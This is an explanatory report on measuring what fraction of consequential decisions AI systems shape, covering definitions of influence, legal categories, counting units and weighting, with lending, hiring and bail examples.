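# Measuring what fraction of consequential decisions AI systems actually shape

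## The question, and the chain from owning an AI system to changing a decision

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems take part in decisions about who gets a loan, who gets a job interview and how a hospital treats a patient. Nobody has yet measured how large a part they play. Many published figures report how many firms, workers or agencies use AI, but these figures vary widely and don't measure the share of consequential decisions that AI shapes. A *consequential decision* is one with a legal, material or similarly serious effect on someone's rights, safety, money, health or opportunities. The *denominator* of the share is the full set of such decisions, and the numerator is those that would have come out differently without AI.

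### A mortgage application

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) describes the usual steps in a US mortgage application. A loan officer, or an algorithm on the lender's website, suggests a type of loan and quickly checks the household's credit score and stated income and assets. Some households then drop out. The rest submit pay stubs, tax returns and account statements, and the lender enters the information into an automated underwriting system, a program that applies the lending standards of the government-related body behind the loan and returns a recommendation. The lender then approves or denies the loan. These programs are older and simpler than today's language models, and whether they count as AI depends on the definition. But the question of influence takes the same form for both, and American mortgage records describe these programs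 unusually well.

Suppose the lender denies the application. To say that the program shaped that outcome, we would need to know that the lender had the program, staff ran this application through it, whoever decided was shown its recommendation, and the denial matched that recommendation. We would also need to know that the same underwriter would have approved the loan with the same file and no recommendation. No lender's file contains that last fact, because the household received only one decision.

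The mortgage records go further than most. The confidential data that lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act include both the program's recommendation and the lender's decision, so Bhutta and colleagues could compare them. Lenders do not always follow the program, and they often impose stricter standards of their own, known in the industry as overlays. These standards make it hard to tell whether the program influenced a decision that matches its recommendation. A lender whose standards are stricter than the program's on every point would deny every applicant the program turns down even without the program, so the program would have changed none of those decisions.

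The reach of these programs is better known than their effect. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan report that in 2023 lenders underwrote around two thirds of US mortgage originations with a system from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. An origination is a completed loan, so the figure excludes households that lenders turned away.

An AI system can also affect the terms of a decision, such as the price of a loan. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large American online lending platform. The platform's underwriting model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated it for Black borrowers, and the profits on the loans suggest that these errors affected prices. Counting only approvals and denials would miss the model's effect on a borrower who got the loan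 but could have been charged a different price without it.

### Five steps

The mortgage questions generalise into a chain of five steps. The table sets them out with invented numbers, following 1,000 mortgage applications.

| Step | Term | In the mortgage case | Applications (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An organisation has the system | Deployment | The program is in operation at the lender | 900 |
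| Someone uses it | Use | Staff at the branch run applications through it | 700 |
| Its output is present in a given decision | Presence | The underwriter has the recommendation for this household | 600 |
| The decision agrees with the output | Agreement | The lender's decision matches the recommendation | 540 |
| The decision would have differed without the output | Counterfactual influence | The same underwriter, lacking the recommendation, would have decided otherwise | 60 |

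*Deployment* means that an organisation has a particular AI system in operation. *Adoption*, the word most surveys use, means more loosely that an organisation or a worker reports using AI for any purpose. A lender that uses AI only to write advertisements has adopted AI, even though it uses none in its credit decisions. *Presence* means that an AI output was available or in use when someone made a particular decision, as it was in 600 of the 1,000 decisions here, or 60%. The *agreement rate* is the share of decisions with an AI recommendation that match it, here 540 of 600, or 90%. *Counterfactual influence* is the share of all decisions that would have been different without the AI output, here 60 of 1,000, or 6%. A journalist could accurately report any of these three percentages from the same table, but they answer different questions.

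The unit of measurement changes partway down the chain. Having a system is measured per organisation, using it per person or team, and presence, agreement and influence per decision. The invented table avoids this difficulty by counting applications throughout. Real statistics seldom do this, so if we learn that nine in ten lenders have a program, we still know little about decisions until we know how many applications each lender handles.

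Each step is normally a smaller set than the one before it. A minor exception occurs when decisions involve amounts. An underwriter who would have lent $200,000 but settles on $250,000 after seeing a recommendation of $300,000 has changed the decision without agreeing with the recommendation. The larger exception is AI that influences a decision even though the decision-maker reports not using it. In business lending, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026), AI tools now score borrowers and draft loan memos before a request reaches the bankers who decide on it, and banks often adopt these tools without updating their own rules. A banker who reads such a memo may not know how it was produced. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study from the research organisation RAND, use the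 term "AI agenda control" for a related case, in which AI systems shape which alternatives human decision-makers see.

In the invented table, the underwriter saw no recommendation for 400 applications. If an automated check at the enquiry stage had changed the outcome of 30 of them, the true influence would be 9% rather than 6%, yet an underwriter could truthfully say in a survey that they had not used AI for any of the 30. The 1,000 applications would also exclude households that gave up after the check, because they never applied. A figure based on reported use can therefore be too high or too low.

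A randomised trial in Colombia gives an idea of how much a system's presence can differ from its influence. For *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, Paravisini and Schoar (2015) worked with BancaMia, a bank that makes small loans to small businesses, when it introduced a statistical credit score in late 2010. Over four months in eight branches, they randomly assigned loan applications to three treatments. In the first, the credit committee decided as before, with no score. In the second, the committee had the score from the start. In the third, the committee had to record an interim decision before seeing the score, knowing that it would see the score immediately afterwards and could then revise its decision.

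Committees never reversed an interim decision after seeing the score. These cases would all be included in a count of decisions where a score was present, but not in a count of decisions the score overturned. Yet when committees had the score, the fraction of applications on which they failed to reach a decision fell by more than 40%. In the group that decided before seeing the score, three quarters of the gain came before the score appeared. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the score worked mainly by giving committee members a stronger incentive to use information they already had.

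Whether that is influence depends on what "absent" means. Hiding a single score from a committee that expects one would have done little, while withdrawing the scoring system would have sent more applications up to a regional manager or back to the loan officer for further enquiries. Influence on individual decisions may also not show up in totals. Compared with similar branches outside the pilot, the pilot branches approved about as many loans of about the same average size, but fewer borrowers defaulted and the loans earned more, which suggests that some applicants fared differently.

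### Santoro's denominator problem

Without a count of the decisions AI shapes, it is as hard to study AI's harms as its reach. Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (2026) that a tally of harms means little until it is divided by the number of occasions on which harm could have happened. If reported AI harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, but people may also be using AI twice as much, or detecting or reporting more of the failures. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to raw incident counts in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, because such counts mix how readily people report incidents, how widely AI is deployed and how often it causes harm per unit of exposure.

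Santoro uses driverless cars as an example of the problem solved. Companies must report crashes and the miles are on record, so a regulator can work out crashes per million miles and compare companies. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, suggest how unusual this is. For driverless cars, they could compare 75 incidents from a public database with the autonomous miles in California's official records. They had no such record for deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of real people, so they used the number of "stars", a kind of bookmark, that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight collections of deepfake software, discounted for age. They call their exposure measures imperfect, and stars don't measure how many fake videos people make.

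Miles work well as a measure partly because software does the driving in each one. A diagnosis or a hiring decision mixes machine output with human judgement, so someone must first decide which ones count as AI-assisted. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems, but notes that employers need not disclose when they use AI to screen applicants, that vendors do not report volumes, and that no regulator tracks automated hiring decisions at scale.

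Santoro wants to divide harms by the number of decisions that AI shapes, whereas the fraction defined at the start of this section divides that number by the total number of consequential decisions. Both fractions need a count of the decisions that AI shapes, which is missing. The total is sometimes easy to find, as with mortgage applications, which lenders must report by law.

Medicine is the hardest case in Santoro's account, because AI touches a patient's care at several levels at once. Santoro considers three possible units for the denominator:

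- **The model output.** Santoro calls this the model inference. It takes in every prediction, risk score or flag that a system generates, whether or not a clinician sees it. A single hospital stay can produce hundreds, and hospital records do not allow anyone to trace which of them contributed to an outcome.
- **The AI-assisted decision.** Here a system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds to it. Hospitals could count these if electronic health records flagged them consistently. Most do not.
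- **The patient encounter.** This covers any encounter during which an AI system is active in some capacity. Existing data come closest to supporting it, but it gives a trivial role for AI the same weight as a decisive one.

The choice of unit greatly changes the result. If a hospital stay involves 200 model outputs, five AI-assisted decisions and one injury to the patient, the injury rate is one per 200 outputs, one per five AI-assisted decisions or one per encounter. Santoro adds that each unit implies a different view of who is responsible. On the five-step chain, the AI-assisted decision corresponds to presence. The encounter comes earlier, close to use, and a model output that no clinician sees may never be present in a decision.

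Better logging would make it possible to count AI-assisted decisions, and Santoro thinks hospitals could close this gap in their records. But even an accurate rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision couldn't show that the AI caused them, because that takes a controlled comparison with unassisted care. The same limit applies to the last step of the chain, where even a perfect log of recommendations and responses would show only whether people agreed with the AI, not whether it changed their decisions.

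### The available evidence, and what forecasters want from it

Several kinds of evidence bear on different points in the chain. In surveys, firms and workers report whether they use AI, which measures adoption. Usage logs are an AI company's records of how people use its product. For example, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) graded real conversations with the chatbot Claude by how far users handed over their decisions. Purchase records, inventories and public registers list the systems that organisations have bought or put into operation. Decision-level records, such as the mortgage data, include an AI output or an indicator of automation for individual cases. Experiments and field studies compare what people decide with and without an AI output, so they provide the most direct evidence of counterfactual influence.

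Forecasters need to know the current share to make a prediction and the later share to check it. The consultancy Gartner (2025) predicted that AI agents would augment or automate half of business decisions by 2027. Nobody can check this prediction because the announcement doesn't give the total number of business decisions or the starting share. "Augmented" is also too vague, since it could cover both a chart that a manager glanced at and a recommendation that changed the manager's mind.

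Other forecasts concern the loss of human control. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, assesses the risk that humans delegate key decisions to AI systems and lose autonomy as a result. One anonymous participant put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% under business as usual and 5% with pragmatic mitigations. A yearly measure of the share of consequential decisions that AI systems shape would let others see whether the world was moving in the direction such estimates assume. Moon and Boudreaux, who model a threshold past which people may be unable to take decisions back, note that there are no widely accepted metrics for tracking how close that threshold is.

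A rise in the share of decisions that AI shapes would still need interpretation. A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, points out that adoption metrics seldom separate uses of AI that strengthen people from uses that weaken them. It suggests testing for rubber-stamping by sending human overseers cases they should flag and checking whether they do. One reader replied that such tests would miss institutional failures, such as when staff notice a fault but don't report it for fear of liability.

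The share also matters inside the companies that build AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that these companies survey their researchers about high-stakes decisions such as launching a training run, dividing computing power between teams or releasing a model. Respondents would tick whether AI generated the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, made recommendations that people adopted without significant modification, or raised a concern that changed the decision. Most of these items record that AI was involved or that people agreed with it, and only the last requires respondents to judge whether the decision would have been different without AI. The paper acknowledges that the answers would be subjective and that researchers might understate AI's contribution to protect their reputations.

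## Which decisions count as consequential, and how to count them

Anyone measuring what share of consequential decisions AI shapes first has to settle which decisions count as consequential. Lawmakers faced a similar problem when they had to say which uses of AI needed special rules. The five sets of rules compared here all cover hiring and lending, but they differ on policing, insurance, medicine and much else. Only two apply as of December 2026.

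### Where the rules draw the line

US federal agencies follow a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It classes a use of AI as "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, health and safety, and access to credit, housing, insurance and jobs. OMB presumes that fifteen kinds of use qualify, including diagnosing patients, assessing the risk posed by asylum seekers and informing bail decisions. The memo was still in force in August 2026, when the head of the federal personnel office told agencies that it takes precedence over the office's own guidance (Kupor, 2026, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*).

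Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a new version that the governor signed on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines a consequential decision as one about a consumer's access to, eligibility for, selection for or pay in seven domains: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. A price or a contract term also counts if it is bad enough to limit someone's access. The law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, though enforcement may start later. LawFuel reported in June 2026 that a court had suspended enforcement until 14 days after it rules on a request by the AI company xAI to block the law.

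Businesses must comply with California's rules on automated decision-making from the same day, according to *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) from the CPPA, the state's privacy regulator. The rules cover "significant decisions", a shorter list than Colorado's. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* describes these as decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or pay, or health care.

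Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article doesn't list domains, but the regulation's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article but keeping the test of legal or similarly significant effects.

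The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their intended purpose. Annex III, its list of stand-alone high-risk systems, includes those used for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement, critical infrastructure, migration, public benefits and the courts. The duties attached to that list were due to start on August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, and National Law Review gives the new date as December 2, 2027. AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, falls under a separate annex, whose duties are due to start in August 2028.

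The table compares how the five treat particular decisions. The federal column covers only decisions by federal agencies, and the GDPR column covers only decisions that software makes alone.

| Decision | US federal memo | Colorado | California | GDPR, Article 22 | EU AI Act, Annex III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job or loan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public benefits | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
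| Insurance | Yes | Yes | Not named | Yes | Life and health only |
| Hospital treatment | Yes | Mostly exempt | Yes | Yes | Emergency triage |
| Action over suspected fraud | Yes, in government services | Excluded | Not named | If serious enough | Financial fraud detection excluded |
| Bail or parole | Yes | No | No | No, a separate directive applies | Yes |
| Child custody ruling | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
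| Removal of an online post | Yes, if protected speech | Excluded | Not named | If serious enough | No |
| Military strike | Listed, but mostly exempt | No | No | No | No |
| Vote on a law, company merger, patient's own choice of treatment | No | No | No | No | No |

Health care is one of the seven domains in Colorado's act, but the act exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, including most hospitals and health insurers, except when they make employment decisions. It also exempts medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration oversees. A count under the act would therefore miss most medical decisions. OMB's list includes attacks that could seriously injure people, but the memo does not cover AI used as part of a national security system, and the Defense Department does not have to publish an inventory of its AI uses.

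The last row contains some of the most consequential decisions. Colorado's definition covers only decisions "about a consumer", which excludes a vote to change the tax code or a board's decision to close a factory, because neither is about a particular person. If the closure leads a manager to choose which workers to dismiss, those choices may count, but the decision to close the factory still doesn't. A patient who stops taking a medicine after asking a chatbot whether to do so has also made a decision that could do serious harm. Rules on organisations' decisions don't cover it, because no organisation made it. All of these decisions can affect people seriously, so they belong in the total.

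Two of the five lists have another drawback as denominators because they cover only uses of AI. A parole decision that an official makes without AI falls outside both "high-impact AI" and Annex III, but leaving such decisions out of the denominator would make the share far too high. Colorado and California define the decision mostly without reference to the technology, so an analyst could apply their definitions to decisions made with or without AI.

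Legal categories also change. The 2024 federal definition covered AI that controls or significantly influences an outcome, and the 2025 definition narrowed this to AI that is a principal basis for one. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found 32 uses that agencies had downgraded between the two years, more than half on the grounds that the AI was not the principal basis. An analyst tracking the legal label from year to year could mistake a change in wording for a change in how agencies use AI.

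### One decision or many

Even if everyone accepted a single list of consequential decisions, they would still have to agree on what counts as one decision. Santoro's three units for hospitals, described earlier, were a way to measure rates of harm, but the choice of unit matters just as much when measuring the share of decisions AI shapes. Suppose clinicians make 20 decisions during each hospital stay, and AI has an independent 5% chance of changing each one. AI then shapes 5% of decisions, but 64% of stays (1 − 0.95²⁰) contain at least one decision it changed. AI's effects probably cluster in certain patients, which would narrow the gap, but the larger unit will still tend to give the larger figure.

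A job application raises the same difficulty because it passes through several screens. Kupor's guidance on federal hiring divides the process into separate uses of AI, such as drafting the job announcement, drafting the plan for scoring candidates, checking résumés against minimum qualifications, and ranking the candidates. Each use gets its own judgement on whether it is high-impact, even though a single scoring plan applies to every applicant for the post.

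A hypothetical employer has ten jobs and 1,000 applicants. Software checks all 1,000 and rejects 700. A recruiter reads the other 300 and sends 50 to interview, and a manager hires ten. That makes 1,350 decisions, and the software was involved in 1,000 of them, or 74%. If each applicant counts as one decision instead, the software was involved in 100%.

The gap is wider for counterfactual influence. Suppose a recruiter doing the first check by hand would have passed 100 of the 700 rejected applicants, and three of those would have been hired. Then the software changed 100 of the 1,350 screening decisions, or 7.4%. It changed six of the 1,000 final outcomes, or 0.6%, because three people missed out on jobs and three others got them instead.

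In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender draws strongly on the score. One refused loan may therefore count as two decisions, the agency's and the lender's.

Cases that nobody opens are even harder to count, because they often leave no decision on file. The AI risks described in OMB's memo include situations where nobody can readily tell that a decision took place, such as when an application ["silently declines to take an action"](#). Software that sorts threats or tips can work this way. According to Brookings, one of the uses that agencies downgraded in 2025 was machine learning to triage threats at FBI field offices.

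Suppose an agency receives 10,000 tips and has the staff to open 200. With the software, 60 of the 200 are tips that officers would otherwise have left alone, so another 60 that they would have opened stay closed. AI therefore changed the decision on 60 of the 200 opened tips, or 30%, and on 120 of all 10,000, or 1.2%. The 30% figure leaves out the 60 people whose tips went unopened, who may have the strongest grounds for complaint. Counting all tips includes them, but the count can't extend to every crime that nobody reported. A workable boundary is to count a case once it enters a queue that someone is supposed to work through, such as tips received, tax returns filed or applications begun.

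For most purposes the best unit to count is the final outcome for one person in one matter, including when nothing happens. This unit fits the idea that a consequential decision has a serious effect on someone, and an organisation can't raise or lower the figure by splitting a process into more steps. In a hospital, the equivalent is each decision to test, treat or discharge where the patient's care could have gone differently. Counts of final outcomes miss some burdens, such as a three-month delay before an approval, so it is worth publishing counts of the separate screening steps as well.

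### Weighting decisions by what is at stake

A plain count treats the removal of a product from an online shop as the equal of a ruling on where a child will live. Weights can correct for this:

share = sum of (weight × shaped) / sum of weights

Both sums run over every decision in the total. "Shaped" is 1 for a decision that AI changed and 0 for any other, and the weight reflects how much is at stake. If every weight is 1, the formula gives the share by volume. The table shows the calculation for an invented example.

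| Domain | Decisions | AI-shaped | Weight per decision | Total weight | AI-shaped weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product delistings | 1,000,000 | 90% | 1 | 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
| Loans | 10,000 | 40% | 100 | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Custody rulings | 100 | 0% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| All | 1,010,100 | | | 3,000,000 | 1,300,000 |

AI shapes 89.5% of decisions by volume (904,000 of 1,010,100) and 43% by weight (1,300,000 of 3,000,000). The volume figure almost entirely reflects delistings. If AI came to shape every custody ruling, the volume figure would rise by about a hundredth of a percentage point, while the weighted figure would rise to 77%.

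But the weighted figure depends just as heavily on a choice. These weights give each domain the same total, so 43% is the average of 90%, 40% and 0%. The share would be 78% if loans and custody rulings were weighted a tenth as much relative to delistings, and 23% if they were weighted ten times as much. A legal list is also a set of weights, with 1 for whatever it includes and 0 for everything else. Colorado's list covers neither delistings nor custody rulings, so under it the share in this example would be 40%.

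There is no agreed way to set the weights. Weighting by money works tolerably well within lending, where a mortgage can count for more than a small personal loan. It would also help with delistings, because one that is trivial for a large retailer may ruin someone who sells from home. Health economists compare treatments by the years of healthy life they add. Researchers cannot use either measure to work out how many refused loans equal one custody ruling. They could ask the public, but the answers would be value judgements, and people would disagree.

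Very large decisions make the method even less reliable. Adding a single vote on going to war to the example, with a weight of 1,000,000, would lower the overall share to 32.5% if AI did not shape the vote and raise it to 57.5% if it did. One uncertain judgement about that vote moves the share by 25 points, which is a good reason to describe such decisions individually and keep them out of the average.

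### A single global fraction, or one figure per domain

Some would still want everything combined in a single global fraction. People could use it to compare countries and years, and forecasters would have a trend to predict. Someone who wants to know whether control over people's lives is passing to machines needs a figure for all domains together, which a table of forty separate ones doesn't provide. Separate figures are also easy to quote selectively. In the example, a software vendor could accurately cite the 90% for delistings, and a government minister could accurately cite the 0% for custody rulings.

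However, a global fraction can change when nothing about AI has. If the number of delistings doubles and AI's part in each domain stays the same, the weighted share rises from 43% to 55%. Statisticians avoid this problem in consumer price indexes by fixing the basket of goods. Similarly, if the number of decisions in each domain is held at its base-year level, the share changes only when AI's part in some domain does. But the basket goes out of date, and it would leave out new kinds of decision that only AI made practical. Comparing countries would also require a common list, and the five sets of rules show that one is still some way off.

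One argument for reporting only by domain is that there is no agreed way to weigh money, health and liberty against each other. The evidence is also uneven. American mortgage lending has detailed records, while military decisions have almost none in public, so a global figure would combine measurements with guesses. A hospital regulator can also act on a figure for diagnoses but can do little with a global figure such as 43%. Santoro would go further and break medical figures down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because totals can hide disparities between groups.

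The best reply to the objection against combining domains is that the figure for each domain is already an average. A single figure for lending covers both $300 advances and mortgages, so whoever publishes it has chosen how to weight them, even if only by counting each loan once. If the report doesn't combine the domains, readers will have to do it themselves, probably by giving the most weight to whichever figure they saw first.

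The domain figures have to come first, because anyone can calculate a global fraction from them but not the reverse. A global figure is still worth having as an index, with a fixed, published list of decisions and results under several sets of weights. Its level would mean little, since it ranges from 23% to 89.5% in the example depending on the weights, but its direction can be more reliable. If AI's share of loan decisions rose from 40% to 60% and nothing else changed, the index would rise under every set of positive weights, by 0.2 points when weighted by volume and by about 7 points with the weights in the table. When AI's share grows in one domain and shrinks in another, even the direction can depend on the weights.

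## What it means for an AI system to shape a decision

Two analysts who agree on which decisions are consequential and how to count them could still disagree about how many AI shaped, because "shaped" can mean at least four things. To illustrate the differences, this section uses a hypothetical bail tool that recommends release or detention for each defendant before a judge rules.

### Four readings

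Here, *presence* means that the judge had the recommendation, *agreement* means that the ruling matched it, and *counterfactual influence* means that the judge would have ruled differently without it. These are the last three steps of the chain in the first section. *Delegation*, which is not on that chain, means that the AI output takes effect with no human review, or with review too slight to change it. The table applies all four terms to six defendants.

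| What happened | Presence | Agreement | Influence | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ran the tool, and the judge ordered release | No | None to compare | No | No |
| The tool recommended release, and the judge read the file and would have ordered release anyway | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The tool recommended release, and a judge who had leaned towards detention reread the file and ordered release | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
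| The tool recommended release, and a judge who thinks it too lenient grew suspicious and detained someone they would otherwise have released | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The judge signed a recommendation to release without opening the file, but would have ordered detention after reading it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The judge signed a recommendation to release without opening the file, and would have ordered release after reading it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

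For these six rulings, the presence rate is 83%, the agreement rate is 80% (four of the five with a recommendation), influence is 50% and the delegation rate is 33%.

A careful judge and an accurate tool will often agree simply because both have the facts right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers on how people use AI advice, warns that agreement may arise this way. In the opposite case, a suspicious judge rejects an option because the tool recommended it. The tool has changed the ruling, but an agreement rate counts it as unaffected.

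Delegation can also occur without influence. If a benefits office lets software decide who meets a fixed age limit, it delegates all of those decisions. But if its clerks would have applied the same limit without error, the software doesn't change any of the decisions.

Counting delegated decisions requires a standard for when human review is too slight. The Colorado General Assembly included a usable one in its 2026 act, which defines "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, consider the primary evidence, and know enough about the system to understand its output and its limits. The reviewer also must not "default to the system output". An auditor can check authority and training from documents, but has to observe how reviewers work to check for defaulting, for example by seeing whether they open the file. A high rate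 of agreement with the system isn't enough to show defaulting, because careful reviewers will also agree often with a good system.

### The decision with the output and without it

Statisticians define influence using *potential outcomes*, the different results that one case would have under different conditions. Let D(1) be the judge's ruling with the AI output, and D(0) the same judge's ruling on the same case without it. The tool influenced the ruling if the two differ, so

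influence = share of cases in which D(1) ≠ D(0)

The definition includes rulings that the tool made worse as well as those it corrected. Many experimenters want to know something narrower. For example, relative AI reliance, a measure in Raees and Papangelis's review, concerns cases where someone gives up a wrong answer for the AI's right one, so it covers only part of the tool's influence.

Each real case reveals only one of D(1) and D(0). A court can estimate the average of each by hiding the recommendation from judges in a randomly chosen half of cases. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) points out that the tool can still run on those cases. Analysts then know what the tool would have recommended and can work out how often judges matched it without seeing it.

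### From 70% and 64% to a range of 6% to 66%

Suppose a court shows judges an AI tool's recommendation in some cases and withholds it in others. Rulings match the recommendation 70% of the time when judges see it and 64% of the time when they don't. The agreement rate is 70%, the override rate is 30%, and the net effect of showing the recommendation is 6 percentage points, which means the tool changed at least 6% of rulings.

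To see why, take 100 typical cases and imagine both rulings for each. Every case then falls into one of four groups:

| | Would match without the tool | Would not match without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matches with the tool** | Match either way | Pulled towards the advice | 70 |
| **Does not match with the tool** | Pushed away from the advice | Match neither way | 30 |
| **Total** | 64 | 36 | 100 |

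The tool changed the rulings in the "pulled" and "pushed" groups and no others. Four steps give the bounds on their combined size:

1. "Match either way" plus "pulled" makes 70, and "match either way" plus "pushed" makes 64. Subtracting one from the other shows that "pulled" is always 6 larger than "pushed".
2. The number of changed rulings is "pulled" plus "pushed", which is therefore 6 plus twice "pushed".
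3. "Pushed" can't be less than 0, so the tool changed at least 6 rulings.
4. "Pushed" can't be more than 30, because only 30 rulings fail to match when judges see the tool. The tool therefore changed at most 6 + 2 × 30 = 66.

Both extremes fit the court's data exactly:

| Group | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Match either way | 64 | 34 |
| Pulled towards the advice | 6 | 36 |
| Pushed away from the advice | 0 | 30 |
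| Match neither way | 30 | 0 |
| **Rulings changed** | **6** | **66** |

The share is exactly 6% only if the tool never pushes a judge away from its advice. That may be nearly true if judges respect the tool, but it is less likely if some judges think the tool is biased, or if an odd recommendation makes them read the file more closely.

For any choice between two options, if the match rate is p with the output and q without it, the share of decisions changed is at least |p − q| and at most the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. The upper bound is not evidence that a tool had any effect. If judges ignored the tool completely, both match rates would be 64%, and the bounds would still be 0% and 72%.

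Splitting the cases into groups can narrow the range. Suppose half of the court's cases are simple and half are complex. In simple cases, 96% of rulings match with the tool and 80% without it, so the tool changed between 16% and 24% of rulings. In complex cases, 44% match with the tool and 48% without it, which gives a range of 4% to 92%. The overall match rates are still 70% and 64%, but averaging the two ranges gives 10% to 58%. The minimum rises because the tool raised the match rate in simple cases and lowered it in complex ones, effects that partly cancel out in the overall figures.

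Another approach is to ask the same person twice, before and after they see the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of the 22 papers they reviewed. The *switch fraction* is the share of first answers that people change after seeing the advice. It equals the tool's influence if the first answer is what the person would have decided with no AI involved, but people who know that advice is coming may give a different first answer. In the Colombian bank trial, the switch fraction was zero, even though the prospect of a score had already changed how committees worked.

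### Judgements that are amounts

Loans and prison sentences come in amounts, and for these the test D(1) ≠ D(0) is too blunt, since a change of one dollar counts as much as a change of $100,000. Research on advice-taking uses a finer measure called *weight on advice*, or weight of advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

The underwriter in the first section would have lent $200,000, saw a recommendation of $300,000 and settled on $250,000. The weight on advice is the $50,000 shift divided by the $100,000 gap between the initial estimate and the advice, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it in full. The weight is negative if they moved away from the advice and above 1 if they overshot it. If the initial estimate equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, so analysts have to leave out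 these cases.

The weight measures how far people yield to advice, not how much the advice changes their decision. An underwriter who starts at $200,000 and gives a weight of 0.9 to a recommendation of $205,000 moves by $4,500. One who starts at the same figure and gives a weight of 0.1 to a recommendation of $300,000 moves by $10,000. To calculate a share of decisions, an analyst also has to choose the smallest change that counts, such as 5% of the loan, and should publish the result for more than one such threshold. The initial estimate is again a stand-in for D(0), with the same weakness as the first answer in a two-step experiment.

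### Without what, exactly?

D(0) is the decision a person would make without the AI output. Someone who has used a tool for years may decide differently without it than someone who never had it. Wang and Baiocchi account for this by defining effects in which each decision can depend on everything the decision-maker has seen so far. Their *skilling effect* compares people who lose a tool after long use with people who never had it, and their *global effect* compares people who always have the tool with people who never do. They found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance addressed how behaviour changes with repeated use.

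An AI tool's measured influence can depend heavily on the baseline. Radiologists who have never used an AI tool might catch 90 of 100 tumours. After two years with one, they might catch 92 with its help but only 80 without it, because they have lost practice. Hiding the tool's output in an experiment would then show a gap of 12 tumours, while comparing them with radiologists who never had the tool would show a gap of 2. The tool's influence as measured by hiding its output could grow every year as skills decline, even if patients' diagnoses stayed almost the same as they would have been had the tool never existed.

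Both figures are useful, because the gap of 12 measures how much the hospital now depends on the tool and the gap of 2 measures how far its diagnoses have moved from what they would have been without AI. Anyone who publishes a share of AI-shaped decisions should say which baseline they used. The never-exposed baseline will become harder to observe as researchers run out of radiologists who have always worked without AI.

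### Hard cases for the counterfactual definition

**The human would have decided the same way anyway.** In the last row of the bail table, the judge signed the recommendation without reading it but would have reached the same ruling from the file. The definition counts this as no influence. That seems wrong to many people, because the recommendation produced the ruling. Philosophers call such cases *pre-emption*. In a standard example, two children throw stones at a bottle. One stone breaks it, and the other arrives a moment later. The child whose stone hit the bottle broke it, even though the other stone would have broken it otherwise. Many philosophers conclude that causing something involves more than making a difference to whether it happens.

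The objection is a good one if the question is who made the decision, but it has less force if the question is how many people's outcomes AI changed, since this defendant goes home either way. Reporting delegation alongside influence deals with most of the problem. It also helps identify a risk that measuring influence alone would miss. If a vendor update introduces errors into the tool, a judge who signs without reading will pass them on to defendants.

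Adding up the separate effects of two AI models can understate their combined effect when either one is enough to produce a decision. Suppose a lender uses one model to score credit risk and another to detect fraud, and either can lead it to refuse a loan. Of 100 refusals, loan officers would have made 20 without any AI. Another 30 depended on the credit model alone and 10 on the fraud model alone. In the remaining 40, which philosophers call *overdetermined*, either model would have been enough. Withdrawing only the credit model would change 30 decisions, and withdrawing only the fraud model would change 10, for a sum of 40. Withdrawing both would change 80. If the lender instead refused loans only when both models flagged the application, the sum would be too high, because removing either model would reverse the same refusals.

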